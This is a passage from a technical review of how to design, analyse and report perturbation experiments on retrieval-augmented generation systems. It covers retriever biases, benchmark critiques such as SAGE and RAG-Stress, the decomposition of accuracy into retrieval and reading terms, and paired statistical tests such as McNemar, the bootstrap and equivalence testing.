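Rephrasing cut the average t by more than half but hardly helped against foils. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it mostly made the scores noisier. Noise alone could lower t, since doubling s halves t even if the average preference d̄ stays the same. They also found that rephrasing made scores correlate *more* strongly with the position of the answer and the repetition of question words.

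Those correlations are good evidence that the bias has not gone away, but they don't fit the noise explanation very well, because random noise should weaken a correlation. Reporting d̄ and s separately would settle whether noise is the explanation. The rewriting also looks imperfect, because it kept the names in the question intact in only 72.5% of cases, and changing a name alters the match that the literal test measures.

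COCO-DR's results also show that the average t is a poor guide to foil accuracy. HyDE raised COCO-DR's t from 4.09 to 7.66, which looks like more bias, but it also raised foil accuracy tenfold. The best result, 26%, depends on training the model on the article that contains the answer. A live system can't do this for each question, because it would first have to find that article.

HyDE and Query2Doc can also search for the wrong thing. When asked where Cesare Mori was born, the model wrote a passage about the death of Cesare Borgia. HyDE searches with that passage alone, while Query2Doc keeps Mori's name in the search. Gains from one kind of search also don't carry over reliably to another. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) found that invented passages helped BM25 the most, presumably by adding words it could match, and often helped a dense retriever much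 less.

### When the answer itself changes the ranking

A dense retriever starts from a language model that has already learned many facts, and those facts can affect how it scores passages. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* tested eight retrievers on pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, the two passages were "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria".

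For each pair, the experimenters measured how much more likely the retriever's underlying model found the usual answer:

x = log p(usual answer) − log p(alternative)

They computed x from an unfinished sentence such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", without a passage. They kept only pairs in which x was positive, sampled 1,000 for each retriever, and checked whether the passage with the usual answer had a larger lead when x was larger. The table gives the results for five retrievers.

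| Retriever | Correlation between x and the lead | Usual answer scored higher | Usual answer scored higher, wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 65.0% |

A retriever unaffected by the answer would favour each passage about half the time. The last column comes from a harder test, in which the usual answer appears in a sentence about something else, such as "Mukul Roy died in India". That sentence doesn't state his citizenship, so the retriever should never favour it over the one that does, but with the largest model it did so 65% of the time.

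Favouring India over Bulgaria could be useful here, since the alternative answers are mostly false. It becomes a problem when several answers are right or when the facts have changed. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, all the retrievers tended to rank evidence for answers to which their models gave a high probability above evidence for other correct answers. The effect sizes in the table are less certain to carry over to real collections, because the test passages are single sentences in which one word is a large part of the text, and the sample excludes every pair for which the model gave the alternative a higher probability.

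An answer swap can therefore change a passage's rank even though its overlap with the question stays the same and its overlap with the original passage hardly changes. If the fact is famous, the swapped passage will probably drop. For Northfield's income, which the model has probably never seen, the passage could rise or fall.

This matters for any swap experiment that runs the search again after editing. Suppose the original passage reaches the prompt for 80% of questions, the swapped passage reaches it for only 60%, and the generator adopts the false answer half the time when it receives it. The experiment would record an adoption rate of 30%, but the rate would have been 40% if the swap had not affected the search. Readers could easily mistake the lower rate for evidence that the generator is less likely to adopt false answers it receives. RAG-Stress avoids this problem because Zhou and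 colleagues gave every system fixed documents.

### Eighteen altered copies of each document

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, applied a much broader set of edits to the documents of BEIR, a standard collection of search tests. Each document received 18 altered versions:

- six changes throughout the text: shuffled sentences, shuffled words, toggled negations, every tenth character deleted, random capitals, and digits in place of some letters
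- six insertions of filler text, at three positions and two lengths
- six deletions, also at three positions and two lengths

They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which gives more credit to relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten results. If a question has one relevant document, at rank i, the score is 1/log₂(i + 1), so first place earns 1, third place 0.5 and anything below tenth place 0. The retention ratio is

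retention = NDCG@10 with altered documents / NDCG@10 with the originals

and the final score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, n / Σ(1/xᵢ), which gives extra weight to the worst ones. Ratios of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored highest at 0.457, the other four embedding models scored 0.389 to 0.426, and BM25 scored 0.240. Some edits are especially damaging to a keyword search like BM25, since "n3t 1nc0m3" no longer matches "net income". Goel and colleagues describe the top result as retaining 45.7% of effectiveness, but the score is a harmonic mean, which a few very damaging edits can pull that low.

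The score is also hard to interpret as a measure of robustness. Toggling a negation or deleting half the text can make a document wrong or useless, and a good retriever should then rank it lower. The altered copies are also searched alongside the originals, which makes the collection 19 times as large, and Goel and colleagues do not explain whether a copy counts as relevant. If it doesn't, a retriever that correctly treats a copy with random capitals as equivalent to the original could lose points when the copy displaces the original in the ranking. The implemented edits include neither paraphrases nor answer swaps, so SAGE is better evidence about damaged text than about wording or answer content.

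### Splitting accuracy into retrieval and reading

An end-to-end test, which runs the search and the generator together, needs to report more than the share of correct answers. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) writes the chance of a correct answer from retrieval as the chance that the search returns the right passages times the chance that the generator then answers correctly. This leaves out the questions that the generator gets right after the search has failed, whether from memory or by luck. The full formula includes them, and has the same form as the earlier estimate based on answer retention:

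accuracy = h·a + (1 − h)·m

where h is the share of questions for which an answer-bearing passage reaches the prompt, a is accuracy on those questions, and m is accuracy on the rest. For a multi-hop question, the search succeeds only if it returns all the necessary passages. The term m takes the place of closed-book accuracy in that estimate, because distractors in the prompt can mislead the generator or make it abstain.

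In this invented example, an experimenter rewords every gold passage in a collection and runs the search again:

| Condition | h | a | m | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Reworded, only retrieval suffers | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Reworded, only reading suffers | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

With the original passages, 1,000 questions give 720 correct answers after a successful search and 40 after a failed one. When rewording harms only retrieval, they give 540 and 80. This 14-point loss in accuracy equals the drop in h times the accuracy gained from having the passage, 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.20). The generator is as accurate as before when it has the passage. In the last row it is much less accurate, but the total is the same, so you can't tell from overall accuracy whether to fix the retriever or the generator.

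When several terms change together, and a prime marks the values after rewording, the change in accuracy is

(h′ − h)(a − m) + h′(a′ − a) + (1 − h′)(m′ − m)

The first part is the effect of retrieval, and the other two are the changes in accuracy when the search succeeds and when it fails. Zeng and colleagues' retrieval score in RARE combines questions where the search succeeded with those where it failed. *Redundancy-Aware Retrieval Evaluation Framework* (2026), a different benchmark with the same acronym, separates these two groups and also splits each by whether the generator can answer without retrieved documents. Accuracy was far higher in every domain when the search had found all the evidence.

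Even when a is reported separately, it can mislead, because rewording changes which questions it covers. Suppose the 200 questions that lost their passage in the example were hard, and the generator had answered 150 of them correctly. The other 600 would then account for 570 of the original 720 correct answers, so a would rise from 90% to 95% although the generator had not improved. Comparing the two versions on only those 600 questions gives 95% for both and removes the false improvement.

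## How to build and report a perturbation study

An experimenter first has to decide whether the claim is about the generator or the whole system. To test the generator, the experimenter runs the search once and edits the retrieved passages afterward, so that each version of a passage appears in the same position in an otherwise identical prompt. To test the whole system, the experimenter puts the edited passages back into the collection, runs the search again, and reports changes in retrieval separately from changes in how the generator uses the passages. It helps to state the claim with a number, for example that rewording the gold passage lowers the generator's accuracy by at least three points on questions about company reports. That number is the smallest effect worth detecting, and it determines how many questions the study needs.

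The next step is to record the model's closed-book answers, since the right reply to an edited passage depends on them. Asking each question five times, rather than once, and sorting the questions into known (right every time), unknown (never right) and unsettled (sometimes right) keeps most lucky guesses out of the known group. The groups should then stay fixed for the whole study, as in RAG-Stress, where Zhou and colleagues never recomputed them after an edit.

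Closed-book answers can also show that the passages weren't helping in the first place. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered passages after retrieval in a small system built on Llama 3.1 8B. The generator was right in 83.7% of runs closed-book and in 77.6% with the unaltered passages. The gap is approximate because the closed-book run needed its own instruction, but eight questions went from right to wrong when the passages were added. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers closed-book and replied "Not enough information" with the passages.

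### Four passages from one

Each combination of wording and answer state is a cell of the grid, and all four versions should come from the same gold passage. For Northfield they could be:

| | Answer present | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Northfield reported net income of $48 million in 2024 | Northfield reported net income in 2024 |
| Reworded | In 2024 Northfield's profit after tax came to $48 million | In 2024 Northfield made a profit after tax |

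RARE lacks the bottom-right cell. A distractor such as the sentence about Northfield's two new plants can't fill it, because it also changes the subject. The safest order is to reword the passage first, check that the answer survived, and only then remove the answer from both wordings. In a longer passage, this means removing the same facts from both versions, including any table or comparison that would let a reader work out the answer. A study of false passages needs two more cells, one for each wording, with the false figure of $84 million.

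Each wording also needs a placebo edit that removes the same number of words from the same number of places as the real edit and leaves the same marker or repair behind. Li and colleagues found that placebo edits caused losses of up to 13 points and that a replacement string could reverse a conclusion, so both the amount removed and the marker or repair must match. The last control is a second run of the unedited prompt.

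The software should log every edit it makes. In an earlier version of his experiment, Fasolino set the number of passages to alter with the rule

m = max(1, ⌊kp⌋)

where k is the number of passages (three) and p the share to alter. At p = 0 the rule still gives 1, so the published "clean" baseline contained an altered passage. It produced 102 correct answers, compared with 115 from prompts that really were clean.

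The rebuilt experiment logged the edits, and the log showed a second problem: the software often failed to make the edits it was supposed to make. It managed to change a number in all three passages in only 6% of cases, because most passages had no number it could change. It managed to insert a negation into all three in 37% of cases. Fasolino therefore withdrew his earlier ranking of which kind of edit does the most harm, since the software had made some kinds more often than others. The results look sensible when sorted by the edits the software actually made. The generator lost 0.4% of its correct answers when no passage had changed, 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

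### Checking the wording and the answer

The experimenter should measure the overlap of every version with the original passage and with the question. In the Northfield grid, both original-wording cells contain five of the seven question words and both reworded cells contain three, so removing the answer doesn't change the overlap with the question. It does lower the Jaccard similarity with the original passage, from 1 to 0.67 in the original wording and from 0.36 to 0.21 in the reworded version, because the passages are so short.

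Rewording here changed the document's word overlap with both the original and the question, so either change could explain a difference between the rows. Two extra versions can separate these effects. Replacing "reported" with "posted" changes only the overlap with the original, while rephrasing the question changes only the overlap with the question.

The experimenter searches each passage for the answer string, then for its aliases, and gives the remaining passages to a judge model along with the known answer. People then check a sample from every cell. In the human check of RAG-Stress's edits, two annotators judged each passage independently and a third settled their disagreements. The share of passages that met every criterion ranged from 86.0% on HotpotQA to 91.5% on TriviaQA-RC. On HotpotQA, the most common fault was a changed relation between the people or things in the question. Answer-removed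 passages need a harder test, in which the checker tries to recover the answer from the remaining text.

The method that scores the replies needs checking too. Zhou and colleagues compared their string matcher with human labels on 450 replies, 150 from each category: correct, planted answer, and neither. The two agreed on 424, or 94.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by luck:

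κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. With three categories of equal size p_e is 1/3, which gives a kappa of 0.91. The errors were not spread evenly. Of the 150 replies that the matcher had put under "neither", 9 were correct and 6 gave the planted answer, and the commonest cause of error overall was an alias or an unusual format.

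An uneven error like this can produce a false effect. Suppose a generator answers 80% of questions correctly from both the original and the reworded passages, but the scorer accepts 97% of its correct replies in the first case and only 90% in the second, because those replies use the new wording. The scores would be 77.6% and 72.0%, and rewording would seem to lower accuracy by 5.6 points. A single error rate for the whole study would hide the difference in scoring, so people need to check replies from each cell.

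### Keeping the rest of the prompt fixed

Within a question, the cells should differ only in the edited passage. That passage should keep its position among the same other passages and stay roughly the same length, which may mean discarding rewordings that change the length too much. Ross and colleagues also truncated every page to 10,750 tokens before transforming it, so that problems with very long prompts would not be confused with the effect of wording. The other passages need checking too, since one of them may repeat the answer.

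Ross and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design. Answer retention was a by-product of each rewriting method, so they could compare wordings only among methods that happened to keep nearly all the answers. The grid avoids this by fixing the answer's presence first, then varying the wording at each level of presence.

The prompt also has to state whether the generator may use its own knowledge, and the scoring has to follow the same rule, which it didn't in RARE. In a control, Fasolino gave the generator three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from the context. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it could have answered most of the questions from its own knowledge. All of these replies would pass under a rule that rewards following the prompt, but most would fail under RARE's rule.

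### Main effects and interaction

The outcome must mean the same thing in every cell. If the score is the share of "expected" replies, comparing columns means comparing accuracy in one with willingness to abstain in the other. It is clearer to analyse the share of correct answers first, then repeat the analysis for wrong answers and abstentions.

In this invented example, the prompt lets the generator use its own knowledge, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

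| | Answer present | Placebo edit | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (high overlap) | 82 | 78 | 24 |
| Reworded (low overlap) | 76 | 74 | 30 |

Let Y(H,1) be the score with high overlap and the answer present, Y(L,0) the score with low overlap and the answer removed, and so on. The main effect of overlap is the difference between the row averages:

(Y(H,1) + Y(H,0))/2 − (Y(L,1) + Y(L,0))/2 = (82 + 24)/2 − (76 + 30)/2 = 0

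The main effect of answer presence is the difference between the column averages:

(Y(H,1) + Y(L,1))/2 − (Y(H,0) + Y(L,0))/2 = (82 + 76)/2 − (24 + 30)/2 = 52

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the answer, one for each wording:

(Y(H,1) − Y(H,0)) − (Y(L,1) − Y(L,0)) = 58 − 46 = 12

Someone who looked only at the main effects would conclude that wording makes no difference. In fact, high overlap raises accuracy by 6 points when the answer is there and lowers it by 6 when it isn't. That could happen if the generator guesses from a passage that closely matches the question, but falls back on memory when the match is poor. (Some textbooks halve the interaction, so a paper should give its formula.)

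Compared with the placebo cells, removing the answer lowers the score by 78 − 24 = 54 points with the original wording and 74 − 30 = 44 points with the reworded version. The interaction is then 10 points instead of 12, so the cutting itself accounted for 2 points of the original interaction.

Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. If a generator's four results on each question were uncorrelated, 1,000 questions would give a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points for each main effect and 5.3 points for the interaction. Halving the interaction's margin would take 4,000 questions. In practice the four results are usually correlated, which makes the margins smaller.

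### Sixty answers lost and forty gained

Since every question appears in every cell, the analysis should compare each question with itself. Suppose that after rewording, 60 of 1,000 questions go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right. Net accuracy falls by 2 points, but 100 outcomes have flipped. McNemar's statistic is

χ² = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0

with p about 0.046. The 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points.

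Pairing narrows the margin of error. If accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, the margin would be 2.0 points either way with pairing, but 3.6 if the two sets of answers were treated as separate samples, which would make the loss look like noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra questions, only results that vary together.

The number of flips in each direction matters as much as the net change. If 20 questions had gone from right to wrong and none the other way, accuracy would also have fallen by 2 points, but the statistic would be 20 and p below 0.00001. That pattern would point to a specific effect of the rewording, whereas 60 losses and 40 gains look more like the result of a generator whose answers change easily.

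A result this close to 0.05 also depends on which version of the test the experimenter uses. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, to correct for approximating whole counts with a smooth curve. That gives 19²/100 = 3.61 and p of about 0.057. The exact test in *MameLoshnLM* (2026) also gives 0.057, which is the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. *ARGORA* (2026) uses a one-sided exact test because its hypothesis is that a method improves answers. A one-sided test for harm would give 0.028 here. Any of these choices is defensible only if made before seeing the counts. The interval is more informative than any of these p-values because it gives the range of plausible losses, from trivial to nearly 4 points.

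### Resampling whole questions

McNemar's test handles one pair of right-or-wrong answers per question. A bootstrap is more flexible for testing interactions or using several rewordings of each passage. The computer draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the study, with repeats allowed, includes all the replies to each question drawn, and recalculates the effect. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

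Resampling individual replies would make the interval too narrow, because replies to the same question are correlated. With five rewordings of each passage and a correlation of 0.6 between results for the same question, 5,000 replies carry about as much information as 5,000/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or roughly 1,470, independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites an estimate that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

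Questions can also be related. When several share a passage, the experimenter should draw whole passages, each with all its questions. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34. Fasolino had 49 question slots but only 37 different questions, so he resampled the 37. His interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%, which shows how little 37 questions can establish.

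### Claims of no effect

A non-significant difference doesn't establish that rewording is harmless, since a small enough study will find nothing whatever the truth is. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The experimenter names in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. (Testing both limits at the 5% level comes to the same thing as using a 90% interval.)

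In the example with 60 losses and 40 gains, the 90% interval for the loss runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. Rewording would therefore count as equivalent to the original with a margin of 5 points, even though the difference is statistically significant, but not with a margin of 3. If the true effect is zero and a tenth of the outcomes flip, a study needs about 950 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, and about 8,600 for equivalence within 1.

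The margin of an equivalence test needs as much scrutiny as the result. In Li and colleagues' check, a replacement string passed if it met any one of three conditions: the interval for its difference from MASK included zero, the difference was under 1 point, or the difference was under 20% of the original masking effect. The first condition is the mistake described above, because noisy data make it easier to pass. The third allowed differences of about 7 points on HotpotQA and 8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so all four alternative strings passed on HotpotQA, including one that scored 5 points below MASK.

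### Many comparisons

Four generators, three effects and two instructions make 24 tests, and at the 5% level about one should be significant by chance even if there are no real effects. Holm's method corrects for this. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. With three tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.046, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first test passes and the second fails, so the third fails too, although 0.046 is below its own limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits a search for effects to follow up. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies either correction to every comparison made, which prevents researchers from correcting only for the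 comparisons they report.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports its results in a good format. For each comparison, its supplementary table lists the flips in each direction, the paired difference with its interval, and p-values corrected for all 40 tests and for the 28 planned ones. In one row, a new prompt raises the number of flawed problems that a model rejects from 15 to 18 out of 20, with four gained and one lost. The interval runs from −7 to +37 points, so 20 problems are clearly too few to tell whether the new prompt helps.

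### Repeated runs and temperature

Some of the 100 flips in the example would have happened without any rewording. Generators pick each token partly at random, and the temperature T controls how much. If l_v is the model's raw score for token v, then

p(v) = exp(l_v/T) / Σ exp(l_i/T)

so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token and a high one spreads it out. Even a low temperature leaves some variation. Fasolino ran 147 pairs of identical prompts at a temperature of 0.1, and the replies matched word for word in 88.4% of pairs. The number of correct answers was almost the same in both runs (115 and 114). Li and colleagues also reran unedited prompts and found a median change of zero in F1 per question, but that is weak reassurance, because nearly half of the questions could change without moving the median.

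In *TempPerturb-Eval*, Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025) studied the combined effect of temperature and document edits. For 600 HotpotQA questions, they gave five models only the sentences needed for the answer. One edit replaced some of those sentences with irrelevant ones from the same article, another deleted them, and a third masked the names in them. They ran each prompt three times at each of several temperatures up to 2.0.

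The edits did more damage at high temperatures. The GPT models' scores began to fall at a temperature of 1.4 and then dropped sharply, while the Llama models' scores began to fall at 0.6 and declined more gradually. The scores of deepseek-reasoner hardly changed. DeepSeek's documentation at the time listed temperature among the settings that this model ignored, which would explain the stable scores even if the model were not especially robust. At 2.0, some replies from GPT-4o were a jumble of code and mixed languages, so the steepest losses come from settings that few working systems would use.

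The scores are hard to interpret. Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in a reply with those in a reference sentence. "Northfield's net income in 2024 was $84 million" would score very well against the same sentence with $48 million. A justified refusal would score badly, and so might a correct one-word reply. The edits also removed or masked sentences whether or not they held the answer. The study is good evidence that a robustness result at one temperature may not hold at another, but it can't show how many answers became wrong, or whether wording or answer content was responsible.

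Setting the temperature to 0 looks like an easy way to remove the noise, but Miller advises against it unless the system will run that way in use. If n questions each get K replies, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is the generator's chance of answering a given question correctly and σ² is the variance of a single reply to that question. Take questions whose chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6, for a total of 1/4 with one reply each. Two replies cut the total by a third and four cut it by half. At temperature 0, in the simplest case, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The randomness is gone, but Var(x) has risen to 1/4, so the total is no better than with one ordinary reply and repeating the question no longer helps.

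A sound plan is therefore to run each version of each prompt several times at the real system's temperature and average the results within each question. The repeats also give a baseline for flips. If two runs of the *original* prompt disagree on 70 of 1,000 questions, and a run of the original disagrees with a run of the reworded prompt on 100, only about 30 of those flips can be attributed to the rewording. Averages vary less between runs than individual answers do. In RAG-Stress, six systems ran five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the standard deviation of their misleading rates was at most 1.6 points.

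### Changing the answer format

The generator's answer format is another arbitrary choice that could affect the result. Du (2026), in *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, tested this on a comparison of two retrieval methods, BM25 and the neural re-ranker BGE. Small open models judged whether up to three documents from one of the methods supported or refuted a claim. Du varied which label meant "supports", whether the labels were A and B or X and Y, and which option came first, giving eight formats for the same task.

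For each format z, the result of interest was q(z), the gain in accuracy from using BGE instead of BM25. The variation between formats was

R = √( (1/8) Σ (q(z) − q̄)² )

where q̄ is the average gain over the eight formats. Before running the models, Du set 1.5 points as the smallest variation that would matter. He then tested six combinations of model and dataset, with 2,119 claims from one dataset and 1,000 from the other.

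None of the six showed variation reliably above 1.5 points, and changing the format did not reliably reverse which method was better in any of them. But only one met the separate condition for ruling out interactions of that size between the format choices. For example, with Qwen2.5-3B on the FEVER dataset, BGE's average gain was 4.0 points and the estimated variation between formats was 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.7. The variation could therefore be negligible or larger than the gain. Du reports this as uncertainty, not as evidence that the gain is stable across formats.

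The audit doesn't extend to generators that write their own answers. It scored whichever of the two labels had the higher probability under the model, and one model's written replies disagreed with that score up to 79.4% of the time. It also compared retrieval methods without editing any passages. A perturbation study could easily adapt the design by asking for a short phrase, a full sentence and a structured field, then reporting the average effect of rewording and how much it varies across the three formats.

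### What to report

| Item | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Results for every cell, including placebo edits and unedited reruns | An average of zero that hides two opposite effects, and damage from the cutting that passes for the effect of a missing answer |
| The same results for each closed-book group | A tie between a cautious generator and one that states falsehoods, and a gap between two collections that comes only from how much the generator remembers |
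| Correct, wrong and abstaining replies as separate counts | A refusal that counts the same as a false figure, and extra caution that looks like lost ability |
| Overlap with the original and with the question | A claim about rewording based on edits that hardly changed the words, and confusion between the two kinds of match |
| Answer retention for each version, and how often a reader can still recover a removed answer | Blame on the generator for an answer that the rewording lost, or for finding one that the deletion missed |
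| The full prompts and the scoring rule | Lost points for generators that did as they were told |
| The edited passages, with edits requested and edits made | A "clean" baseline with an altered passage in it, and a ranking of edits that differ mainly in how often they worked |
| Scorer and judge errors in each cell, checked against people | A strict scorer that makes rewording look harmful |
| Model versions, dates, temperature and number of runs | A change in the model or its settings that looks like an effect of the passages, and ordinary randomness that looks like fragility |
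| Flips in both directions, intervals, and every comparison planned or made | A small net change that hides many changed answers, a failure to find an effect presented as proof that there is none, and a lucky result picked from dozens |
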